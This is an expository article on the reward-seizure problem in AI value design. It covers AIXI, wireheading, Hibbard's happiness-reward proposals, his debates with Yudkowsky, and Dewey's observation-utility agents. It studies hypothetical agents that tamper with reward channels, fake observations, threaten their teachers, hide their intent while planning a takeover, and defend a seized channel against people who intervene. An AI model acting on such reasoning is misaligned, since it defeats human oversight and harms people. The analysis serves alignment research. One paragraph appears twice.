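# From reward signals to utility over a learned world model: how the reward-seizure problem changed AI value design

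## Rewards, utility functions and world models

Reward seizure is a predicted failure of machines that maximize a numerical score. Such a machine may find that it can score higher by taking control of whatever produces the number than by doing the task its designers intended. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can over time. Reward is a number that the program receives as part of its input. Some machinery always lies between the events a designer wants to reward and the number that arrives. This machinery, called the reward channel, can include a sensor, a cable, a scoring program, and sometimes a person at a keyboard.

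Early designs for safe advanced AI gave the machine its values through a reward signal. Critics argued that a capable machine would take control of that signal, and Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) formalized this criticism with the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Two responses soon followed. Daniel Dewey proposed a rule that scores the agent's whole record of experience, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed one that scores the state of the world as the agent's learned model describes it. Both rules use the same mathematical description of an agent, which needs to be explained first.

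### The loop of action and observation

At each time step *t*, the agent sends an action to its environment and then receives an observation. For a robot, an action might be a motor command and an observation a camera image. The full record so far, written *h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *aₜ*, *oₜ*), is the interaction history, and it is the only information the agent has. A single image seldom shows everything that matters (there may be a mess behind the door), so the theory lets each decision depend on the whole history and not only on the latest observation.

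In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) split each input into a regular part and a reward because, except in special cases, designers don't know what environment the machine will work in and have no formula for what they want from it. But people will eventually be part of that environment, and by giving rewards they can tell the machine what is good and bad without writing the goal down. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the stronger claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a signal the agent receives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) quote this claim as the reward hypothesis in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

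In Hutter's formal version, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines, idealized computers, which share one tape for actions and one for inputs. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. This separation does not guarantee that the agent will leave its reward alone. The environment machine computes everything that happens in the world, and if that world contains a camera within reach of the robot's arm, some sequence of actions changes the camera's output. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) stresses that reward has to come from a physical thing, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, even when it is as abstract as the score in a board game. The agent's private tape does protect its own program, but Ring and Orseau thought even that unrealistic, since a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

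### Choosing an action

The agent plans by looking ahead. For each action open to it, it considers the observations that might follow, how likely each one is under its present beliefs, what it would do next in each case, and so on into the future. It adds up the scores along each possible future, gives later steps less weight or none, and takes the action with the highest expected total. In one line:

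$$v(h) \;=\; w(|h|-t)\,u(h) \;+\; \max_{a}\,\sum_{o}\rho(o \mid ha)\,v(hao)$$

Here *v*(*h*) is the value of a history *h*, *t* is the time at which the agent is planning, and |*h*| is the number of steps in *h*. The expression *ha* is the history extended by an action, and *hao* is that history extended by an observation. The function *w* discounts later steps, and ρ(*o* | *ha*) is the probability the agent assigns to observing *o* after doing *a*. The utility function *u* is part of the agent's design and scores possible histories, usually between 0 and 1. The value of a history is its current score plus the value of its best continuation, averaged over possible observations. The agent takes the action that attains the maximum.

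The formula does not specify *u*. If *u*(*h*) is the latest reward in the history, the formula describes a reinforcement learner. With a different *u*, it describes an agent that plans the same way but pursues something else.

The formula also doesn't specify where the beliefs ρ come from. AIXI, the idealized agent that Hutter defined, derives them by treating every computer program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis about the environment. Each program *q* gets a starting weight of 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the program's length in bits. This favors simple environments, since a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. As the history grows, AIXI drops the programs whose output disagrees with it and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the rest. The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in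 the 1960s. AIXI combines these beliefs with the planning rule and uses reward as its utility.

People often call AIXI the most intelligent possible agent. More precisely, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. No one can run AIXI, because no algorithm computes it. Hutter constructed a cut-down version that considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*, but its computing time grows as *t* · 2^*l*, so each extra bit of program length doubles it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not include plans for building a combustion engine.

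The idealization is still useful for studying reward seizure because it rules out bad training as the explanation. If an agent with nearly perfect foresight interferes with its own score, the fault must lie in what it was maximizing, and making the agent more intelligent will not help.

### A cleaning robot and its camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, and so might close its eyes instead of cleaning. With some invented numbers, we can follow the same robot through three choices of *u*.

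Suppose the robot has a camera that shows the whole office, which has four messes on the floor. Each mess takes two steps to clean. The robot plans twenty steps ahead and gives each step equal weight. It can also put a cap on the lens in one step.

Suppose first that the robot maximizes the reward it receives. A scoring program outside the robot's planning software checks each image and sends a 1 if the image shows no mess and a 0 if it shows any. If the robot cleans, the first clean image arrives at step eight, for a total reward of 13. If it fits the cap straight away, every image is black and so shows no mess, for a total of 20. Cleaning afterwards would add nothing. The robot could also get 20 by altering the scoring program to always send a 1, and it would still be able to see. Neither action counts as cheating under the planning rule, which only requires the robot to maximize its total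 reward.

The scoring program can be replaced with a utility function over the robot's interaction history, fixed in the robot's design. The obvious choice assigns a history 1 if its latest image shows no mess and 0 otherwise. The robot then gains nothing by tampering with an outside score, because no outside score enters its calculations. But the lens cap is still worth 20 against 13, as before.

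But a history holds actions as well as images, so the designer can make the function ignore any image that arrives while the cap is on, according to the robot's own record of its actions. Covering the lens then scores nothing. Parking with the camera against a wall still scores 20, though, so the designer has to add an exception for walls, then one for dark cupboards, then perhaps one for soapy water that fogs the lens. In principle the list can be completed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites a result that some function of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but adds that such a function often involves long and complicated dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use. To score every history correctly, the function would have to compute from the actions and images whether the office is clean.

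The agent works that out with a world model, its learned account of how the environment works and what state the environment is in, including the parts the agent cannot see. The robot can then score each step by the state its model describes, with 1 if the office contains no mess and 0 if it contains any. When this robot considers the lens cap, its model predicts that the images will be black and the four messes will still be on the floor, so twenty steps with the cap on score 0. Cleaning scores 13, as before. Fitting the cap and then cleaning blind would take a step longer and risk missing something, so the cap is now a slight disadvantage. When the robot is unsure of the state, it weights the scores by probability. If its model gives a one-in-ten chance that a night cleaner has already cleaned the office, a step with the cap on scores 0.1.

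This result depends on the robot's model correctly representing that a lens cap blocks the camera's view without cleaning the floor. A robot that had learned that black images mean clean floors would fit the cap, just as the reward maximizer would. The designer also faces a new difficulty, because the utility function has to refer to messes in a model that does not exist until the robot has learned it. Hibbard's 2012 formulas were a first attempt to define such a function.

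Mathematically, a utility function over histories covers the other two kinds. Reward is part of the history, so "the latest reward" is one function of it. The agent also computes its model from its history, so a score for the model's state indirectly scores the history. The world model lets a designer write down a function that would otherwise be an unmanageable list of exceptions. Researchers are still working on the general case. Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to utility functions over whole histories only in 2025, and one obstacle was that some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output after a finite time. A designer who interprets such a stop as the agent's death has to decide how much utility to assign to a history that ends early.

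### Olds and Milner's rats

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward channel instead of doing the rewarded task. The word comes from science fiction of the late 1960s, but the idea goes back to a real experiment that Olds and Milner (1954), at McGill University in Montreal, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

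James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that rats will seek out electrical stimulation of part of the brain. Norgren (2015) relates in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds, a psychologist with almost no surgical experience, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but placed it well forward of the target. He let the rat loose on a table top and switched on the current whenever it visited a particular corner, and the rat kept going back there. When he stimulated it at a different spot instead, it came to prefer that spot. Milner then built a box with a lever that let the rats switch on the current themselves.

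NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send current into their own brains. The lever worked for three hours and did nothing for another thirty minutes, and Olds and Milner compared the share of time the rats spent pressing it in each period. At some electrode sites the rats pressed often and for hours, at others they avoided the lever, and at many the current made no difference. Olds gave more detail in a 1956 *Scientific American* article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces. After 24 hours without food, one rat could roam a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms, but it received brain stimulation halfway down the right arm. It stopped there every time and never reached the food.

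The experiment is a good model of reward seizure because the same kind of current was used in two ways. While Olds held the switch, he used the current as a training signal and could steer a rat to almost any place in a box. Once the rat had the lever, the current served only the rat's purposes. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says the parallel with reward-maximizing software is exact, because in both cases the subject has an action that raises its own reward directly, and takes it.

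The likeness is loose in other respects. The rats did not plan any of this. The experimenters installed the wire and the lever, and a rat learned what the lever did by pressing it. Software that learns purely by trial and error would also have to find its lever by chance, but an agent that follows the planning rule can predict the payoff from its model and prepare for it. When Olds turned off the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. If someone threatened to cut the power, an agent with a long horizon would have reason to secure the supply beforehand. The comparison with drug addiction fails for a related reason. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-maximizing agent can still reason and take in information about the world, because only the reward number has to change.

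Pleasure is another poor guide. Olds at first took the rats' pressing as a sign that the current felt good. Later studies of food reward in rats, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts first-hand, separated "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. The review *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* reports that researchers now tend to interpret this kind of stimulation as wanting, with or without enjoyment. The argument about machines requires neither wanting nor liking, only a number and a planner that maximizes it. Brains may not have a single location for such a number. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, argue that the rewarding effect reaches behavior by at least two separate routes, whereas in AIXI reward is by definition one component of the input.

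The analogy is weakest for agents that have no reward signal. The robot that scores its own images has no lever to press, but it can still raise its score by fitting the lens cap. Its failure is self-delusion, which means that it deliberately falsifies its own observations so that they score well. Hibbard regarded the delusion box as the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to such agents.

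## Human happiness as a machine's reward, 2001 to 2008

Ten years before the delusion box, Hibbard proposed a reward signal as the way to make very capable machines safe. He defended the idea for most of a decade, though he later became a critic of reward signals. In his *Computer Graphics* column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) predicted intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones shortly after. He wanted designers to make these machines care about human happiness.

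The familiar alternative was a set of rules, such as science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (1942). The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Hibbard thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. His *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002) adds that the laws would protect nobody if machines decided the unclear cases, and that the complexity of those cases would overwhelm people if they had to decide instead. He compared the laws to expert systems, programs that work from a fixed list of rules, and thought the real world too complex for any such list.

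### From smiles to life satisfaction

Under the 2001 proposal, designers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine, which receives positive reward when people are happy and negative reward when they are unhappy. That machine then learns to predict future human happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict share prices, and uses the predictions as values too.

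Hibbard gave no formulas, but the design fits the planning rule for a reward maximizer. If *R* is the trained recognizer, which the designers fix in advance, and *oₜ* is what the machine's cameras and microphones pick up at time *t*, then

$$u(h) \;=\; R(o_t)$$

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because maximizing it might reinforce behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to value people the way a mother values her children, caring about each one and attending most to the one who needs it. He also wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest, because people would not understand its thoughts well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs.

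In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning, because he expected the world to change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. The recognizer receives reward when the people it currently recognizes agree with its classifications. Separate processes that learn how to act in the world receive reward for human happiness, as the recognizer currently measures it. To address the dangers he had seen, Hibbard also proposed that the machine should give heavy weight to the long term and count unhappiness more than happiness. It should continue to count people after they die, at the unhappiest possible value, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people.

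In the next version, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), the machine should look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Hibbard considered writing a formula for human well-being but thought that letting people express their own would be better for human freedom. The machine should also put the least happy people first, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls, though he noticed that a few inconsolable people might then absorb all of its effort.

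He had also become more cautious about letting a machine pursue better predictions. In 2002 he had thought this safe because the machine would pursue them only to serve people. By 2005 he feared that it might take resources people needed, so he proposed that it expand its computing only when its model predicted a net gain in human happiness.

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) recast the proposal as a bargain. Any mind with much more than normal human intelligence, whether a machine or an enhanced person, would have to value "the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". It would classify people and their emotions by the general human consensus, and keep relearning that consensus. Hibbard now wrote of combining everyone's happiness into a single reinforcement value. He had earlier worried about using a single number, but a reinforcement learner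 needs one, so the question became how to calculate it. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) acknowledged an error in the original column and described the 2004 and 2008 papers as cleaned-up repetitions of the same idea.

### Why reinforcement looked attractive

*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) describes reinforcement learning as separating a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. Hibbard's 2008 paper divides a mind into the values it is rewarded for, the algorithms that learn behavior, a model of the world, and a discount rate for future rewards. Hibbard admitted that nobody yet knew how to build algorithms or a world model good enough for general intelligence. But people could already discuss which values and discount rate such a machine should have.

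Reinforcement also spared the designer from writing the values out. Most of us can tell whether a friend is happy without being able to define happiness, and a recognizer can learn from examples of such judgments. In a message posted on May 26, 2003, Hibbard gave a further reason. A machine needs values before it can start learning by reinforcement, but it must learn a great deal before it can connect a phrase such as "universal altruism" with experience and so give it meaning. A goal stated in words would therefore come too late, whereas a recognizer of faces and voices could supply reward from the beginning. Hibbard thought that such a recognizer could be built with current or near-future technology. He also expected human values to keep developing, and a machine rewarded for people's happiness would follow them.

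### Drugs and mannequins

The dispute began in May 2003 on two mailing lists. Hibbard had criticized the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays benevolent as it becomes more capable. His complaint was partly political, because the guidelines used words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, and he expected corporations and governments to define them to suit themselves. Yudkowsky replied on May 10 that few people want to destroy the world on purpose. He was more afraid that someone would get the definitions wrong and build a machine that did not behave as its designer expected.

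On May 14 another participant, Durant Schoon, suggested how happiness might fail as a definition. If the machine followed its values literally, tiny "bliss-bots" might invade everyone and alter their brain chemistry. Hibbard replied two days later that brain chemicals give short-term but not long-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn the difference.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that would make advanced AI safer. On May 29, Hibbard posted a draft covering any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed might be 10¹⁵ operations per second. The machine's only initial reinforcement value had to be human happiness, calculated by an algorithm that behavior experts had trained on facial expressions, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions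 of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

Hibbard answered on May 30 that intelligence is essentially a simulation model of the world that predicts how behavior affects values in the long term. A machine needs such a model to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which of its past actions caused a later reward. He thought Yudkowsky had described a stimulus-response loop that satisfies immediate values, and that such a loop has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine, he argued, would learn that happiness is associated with family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction.

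Hibbard compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which starts from touch, warmth, milk and smiles and grows into a rich set of values about her. As another example, he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any values defined by what a machine can sense. He was right about that, since a cleaning robot that looks for messes with a camera faces the same objection.

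### Smiley faces

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked the lists for comments on a draft chapter about AI and global risk. In it he quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a machine with those values, given enough power, would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also used a story about the US Army, which *Magical Categories* (2008) tells at more length, with a warning that it may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly classified all 100 photographs held back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

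Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a super-intelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it.

Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote on June 6, meaning that the machine does not first review its values and reject them if they lead it to do the wrong thing. A young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so trainers have no chance to mark them as mistakes. By the time it can make them, the number of smileys far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

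Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote on June 6, meaning that the machine isn't given its values to review and reject if they do the wrong thing. A young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get to mark them as mistakes. Once it can, the trainers' frowns count for very little against the number of smileys.

In his June 12 answer, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. Any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels. Sorting pictures into the classes a person has in mind is harder, because pictures do not come with labels. In his example, the training data are three smiles marked as positive and some dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as negative. The machine later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and smiley faces. A rule that counts smiley faces as smiles and a rule that does not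 would both fit the training data perfectly. More computing power does not determine which rule the machine will use.

*Magical Categories* illustrates how many such rules there are with black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into two classes is 2 raised to that number. A learner can make progress only because it favors some rules over others, and the rules it favors may not be the ones we would favor.

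In his last reply, on June 15, Hibbard pointed out that people understand one another because they mostly agree on classifications. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do wherever they have a consensus, and that the consensus is very clear that a tiny smiley face is not a human. He also objected to Yudkowsky's use of the tank story, because reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem that many algorithms might solve, and he had never proposed the kind of network in the story.

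### Misclassified smiles, faked smiles and altered people

The dispute mixes three objections. The recognizer may misclassify its input. The machine may produce the signs of happiness without the happiness. Or it may alter people so that they become happy, or appear to be, in a way that nobody wanted. Yudkowsky put the drug and the mannequins in the same paragraph, and Hibbard answered both by appealing to a model of the world.

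Hibbard's replies work best against misclassification, but his appeal to super-intelligence does not rescue the 2001 design, which fixes the recognizer before the more capable machine exists. Even a machine that can tell a smiley from a person could earn reward for making smileys if the recognizer gives them a high score. The 2004 design does better because it rewards the recognizer for agreeing with people, which gives the machine a reason to use its intelligence to classify as they do. If it asks real people about each new kind of case, they will tell it that smileys do not count as people. However, the recognizer also determines whose agreement matters, so if it mistakes a mannequin for a person, it will count the mannequin's apparent judgment too.

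The problem of faked happiness is harder to answer because it arises even if the recognizer makes no mistakes. Yudkowsky imagined a recognizer that classified every human expression exactly as Hibbard would, and argued that a powerful enough machine would still "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". Hibbard's charge of contradictory assumptions does not apply here, since this machine can tell a smiley from a human face. A person's face is part of the reward channel in this design because it lies between the person's happiness and the number the machine receives, so wiring the face into a smile is wireheading.

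A model of the world helps a machine avoid some harmful ways of making a person smile, but not all of them. In an invented example, a machine looks after one person for 1,000 days, and its recognizer scores the person's expression each day from 0 to 1. A good life scores 0.7 a day. A drug scores 1 a day for fifty days, then 0.1 a day once the person is addicted and ill. A machine that plans only ten days ahead chooses the drug, by 10 to 7. If it plans for the whole period, it chooses the good life, by 700 to 145, so Hibbard was right that foresight rules out drugs of this kind. But wiring the face into a smile scores 1 every day, for a total of 1,000, so the machine with foresight chooses that over the good life. A more accurate model would only help it carry out the plan.

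Hibbard's best defense against faking was to broaden what the recognizer looks at. On June 8, 2006, he wrote that people express their emotions through what they say and the whole way they live. A machine would then have to fake conversations, friendships and work as well as smiles, and at some point making people happy might be easier. This is an improvement, but the reward still depends on the display, so the machine could do just as well by making the display easier to fake. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference in the 2004 design either, because a machine can also manufacture signs of people's agreement. His example was tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

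Hibbard's replies deal with some ways of altering people. He had an answer to drugs that bring misery later, but in the June 8 exchange Robin Lee Powell, another participant on the list, pointed out that a machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on, so that the pleasure never ends. Hibbard replied that most people would not call this long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine's judgment would match theirs. That reply may well be enough if the recognizer is trained on today's people. If the recognizer scored permanent bliss at 0.1 a day, the total over 1,000 days would be only 100.

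The reply fails if the machine can also alter the people whose judgment it has to match. The 2004 recognizer learns from people as they are at the time, so the machine could raise its reward by making them easier to satisfy or more willing to agree with it. Hibbard could not simply forbid the machine to influence human values, because he wanted it to have some influence on them. In 2003 he had hoped that such a machine would learn that tolerant people are happier and would promote tolerance, which would also raise its reward.

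The world model that Hibbard appealed to in 2003 served a different purpose from the one in his 2012 formulas. It predicted the consequences of actions, so it belongs to the beliefs ρ in the planning rule, while the utility *u* was still the recognizer's score. This also holds for his 2001 suggestion that predicted happiness could serve as a value, because the machine learns what counts as happiness from the recognizer. Schoon had remarked that happiness is a signal that a goal has been achieved, not a goal in itself. Hibbard replied on May 16, 2003 that happiness plays different roles in the human brain and the AI's. In humans, it is the signal of positive values, and "observation of that signal is the positive value for the AI".

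## The case that a reward maximizer takes over its reward, and Dewey's alternative, 2005 to 2011

The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky concerned one kind of reward, the signs of human happiness. Between 2005 and 2011, researchers developed a more general argument that a capable reward maximizer will take over its reward channel, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. The argument has three premises: the agent plans over the real world, including the machinery that delivers its reward; its final goal is to receive reward; and it has some way of getting control of the channel. If all three hold, the agent will seize the channel whenever it expects more total reward from doing so than from doing its assigned task.

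### Hutter and Yudkowsky on AIXI

Hutter raised the possibility on page 239 of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. If people hand out the rewards, he wrote, a sufficiently intelligent agent may get more of them by psychologically manipulating or threatening its teachers. He thought any intelligence superior to ours would pose this problem, so he did not consider it a particular flaw of AIXI. If there are no people to manipulate, for example because the reward serves the agent's survival, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". Hutter thought it would probably resist, because the hack was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most people's refusal to take hard drugs.

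The comparison covers only some kinds of hacking. Suppose a robot gets its reward from a gauge on its battery. If it jams the gauge at "full" and stops recharging, it collects the top reward for perhaps fifty steps and then shuts down permanently, so a robot with a long horizon won't stop recharging. But it could jam the gauge and keep recharging, collecting the top reward for as long as it ran. Hutter's reason also doesn't apply to an agent with human teachers, since threatening them might well help it survive.

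Hibbard later cited page 239, along with Dewey's work, for the general problem with reinforcement learning. Hutter has been more reserved. When Yudkowsky reported that Hutter had come to see that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button, Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions.

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list post of January 21, Yudkowsky (2005) wanted designers to prove that an AI would keep some chosen property, which he called an invariant, however often it rewrote its own code. He used AIXI to show that such a proof can be valid and still useless. Someone might build a self-improving version of AIXI and prove that it will always maximize its reward channel. But the machine might change what "reward channel" refers to, replacing the big green button its designers had attached with an internal counter that is easy to increment.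 The counter would still fit the formal definition, so the theorem would be true without making anyone safer.

Yudkowsky then argued that even if everything worked exactly as Hutter had specified, AIXI would rearrange its future light cone, meaning everything it could ever affect, to make its reward channel as likely as possible to stay at its maximum. It would give no weight to anything else, including human lives. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would examine the entire process that had produced it, including its fallible programmers, and report anything a person would call a mistake. He hoped it could verify the programmers' intentions with a probability of perhaps 90 percent, but he was still trying to work out how.

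### When seizing the channel pays

Neither of them put numbers on the choice, but an invented example shows how it depends on the time left. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, for a total of 600. To take over the reward channel, the agent must first spend 100 steps on preparations that earn nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent then gives itself a reward of 1 at every remaining step. If the attempt fails, it gets nothing more. The expected total is 0.8 × 900 = 720, so the agent makes the attempt. With only 200 steps left, honest work would earn 120 and the attempt only 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the agent keeps working.

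In general, let *T* be the number of steps left, *c* the number of unpaid steps, *p* the chance of success and *g* the honest pay per step. Seizure is the better plan when

$$p\,(T-c) \;>\; g\,T$$

With the numbers above, the two plans are equally good at 400 steps. An agent might therefore behave well on every assignment shorter than that and seize the reward channel on the first longer one, even though its goal and abilities have not changed.

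By the same inequality, the designers could raise the reward for honest work to 0.8 or more per step, so that an attempt with a 0.8 chance of success would never be worthwhile. But that leaves little room to reward excellent work more than ordinary work, and it fails if the agent can improve its odds. Suppose the agent works honestly for 200 steps at the original reward while learning its way around the building, which raises its chance of success to 0.95. It collects 120 during those steps and expects 0.95 × 700 = 665 afterwards, a total of 785. This is more than it would expect from attacking at once, and during those 200 steps no one could tell it from an honest agent by watching it work.

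Discounting future reward is another possible safeguard. If the agent values reward at each step 1 percent less than at the step before and has no fixed end date, honest work is worth 0.6/0.01 = 60. The attempt is worth about 29, because the first stolen reward arrives 100 steps late and by then counts for only 37 percent of its full value. But the same discounting makes the agent neglect any honest project that takes a few hundred steps to pay off, and people mostly want advanced AI for long projects. It also doesn't deter the agent from seizing its reward when that takes only three steps.

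If the attempt succeeds, the agent receives the highest possible reward at every step, but it can still lose the channel. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance at each step that someone cuts it off permanently, the agent expects about 593 of the 900 remaining rewards. If it can reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, it expects about 861. Spare power supplies, guards and control over the people who might intervene could all reduce the risk further, and each is worth having as long as it protects more reward than the agent gives up to get it. This is why Yudkowsky expected AIXI to go on rearranging the world after the reward itself could rise no higher. The gains from further protection shrink, and an agent with few steps left, or one for which expansion is riskier than staying put, would stop early.

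### Omohundro's counterfeit utility

Steve Omohundro reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper about behavior he expected from almost any advanced AI. He wrote of "counterfeit utility", which an agent obtains when it produces the measure of success without the success. Yampolskiy (2014), who draws on Omohundro, gives the example of counterfeit money. Money is meant to measure the value of goods and services, but a counterfeiter makes it without producing either.

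Omohundro expected AI systems to protect themselves against tampering with their own measures of success. He imagined a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win, with a counter in its memory to keep the tally. The machine could simply increment the counter. But if its model of the world correctly represents chess games and winning, it will predict that doing so would win fewer games than playing. If it expects 600 wins from playing and none from incrementing the counter, for example, it has good reason to keep the counter accurate, because its utility is the number of wins.

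Yudkowsky's AIXI and Omohundro's chess machine can be equally intelligent and have equally easy access to a counter, but their final goals differ. AIXI maximizes the number it receives, so getting that number by an easier route counts as success. The chess machine maximizes an outcome its model describes and uses the counter only to keep track of that outcome. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on the designers successfully giving the machine that goal, and he had no formula for doing so.

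### Dewey's change to the formula

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, a paper for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, argues that reinforcement learning can only produce real-world agents with the goal of maximizing expected reward. Since people have other goals, such agents will often work against them. Dewey therefore rejected the second premise of the seizure argument and designed an agent with a different final goal.

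He started from AIXI's rule for choosing an action. Let *m* be the last step of the agent's life and *hₘ* a complete history up to that step, and write *P* for the probability the agent assigns to a history given its past and its next action. At step *k*, a reward maximizer chooses

$$a_k \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\,\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_{k-1}a)\,\bigl(r_k+\dots+r_m\bigr)$$

This is the planning rule from the first section with reward as the utility, written out over complete histories and with every step weighted equally. Dewey replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function *U* that the designers fix in advance:

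$$a_k \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\,\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h_{k-1}a)\,U(h_m)$$

Dewey called an agent that follows this rule an observation-utility maximizer. If *U* ignores the number on the reward wire, the 720 in the earlier example does not enter the calculation. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, from the same year, also scores histories by its own function.

In April 2011, Hibbard objected to a draft, arguing that the new agent was still a reward maximizer, because one could get identical behavior by setting every reward to zero except the last and defining the last as the expected utility. Dewey answered that rewards are part of what the environment sends, so a designer can't simply define them to be the expected utility. To supply such rewards, someone could build a box that computes *U* from the history and sends the result to a reward maximizer. That agent and Dewey's would behave alike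 until one of them found a way to open the box. The reward maximizer would then gain by making the box send a higher number, but Dewey's agent would not, because it doesn't use the box.

Curt Welch made a physical version of the objection that month, in a newsgroup thread about the draft that Tyler (2011) started under the same title, *Learning What to Value*. Welch argued that any agent someone builds must contain hardware that calculates the expected value and other hardware that picks actions to maximize the result. The calculating hardware is part of the physical world whether or not we call it part of the agent, so, he argued, an intelligent enough agent will discover that it can tamper with that hardware.

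Welch was right that the agent could tamper with its value register, but whether it does depends on how its hardware uses its predictions. If the agent picks whichever action it predicts will leave the largest number in the register, it will tamper. If it uses *U* to score the predicted history, doctoring the register doesn't improve the score, just as the false tally didn't help Omohundro's chess machine. Dewey's formula describes only the second kind of hardware and doesn't guarantee that engineers will manage to build it. Tyler saw some advantage in putting the goal inside the agent, so that it no longer has to reconstruct the goal from a signal, but he still expected such systems to wirehead unless their designers took special care. Welch allowed that some designs might entangle the value calculation so thoroughly with the rest of the machine that the agent would break itself by trying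 to tamper with it.

### Goals, memories and sensors

Dewey argued that an observation-utility maximizer would leave its utility function, its memories and its sensors alone. The cleaning robot from the first section is a good test of all three claims. Suppose *U* counts the clean images in the robot's history over twenty steps, so that cleaning the office scores 13.

The robot could rewrite *U* so that every history scores 20. Afterwards it would have no reason to clean, and the four messes would appear in every image. But the robot decides whether to rewrite *U* using the *U* it has now. The predicted history contains no clean images, so it scores 0 under the current *U*, and the robot keeps its goal and cleans. Later work called this kind of planning "current-reward-function optimization": the agent scores the future by its present rule even if the rule might change.

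Falsifying memories fails for much the same reason. The robot could replace its record of a dirty office with a record of a spotless one, but this would not change any image it had actually received, and a robot that remembered a spotless office would probably leave the messes where they were. Its present *U* again predicts a score of 0. This assumes that *U* applies to what the robot actually did and observed. If the engineers built a robot that scored the contents of its memory file at the end, it could score 20 by editing the file.

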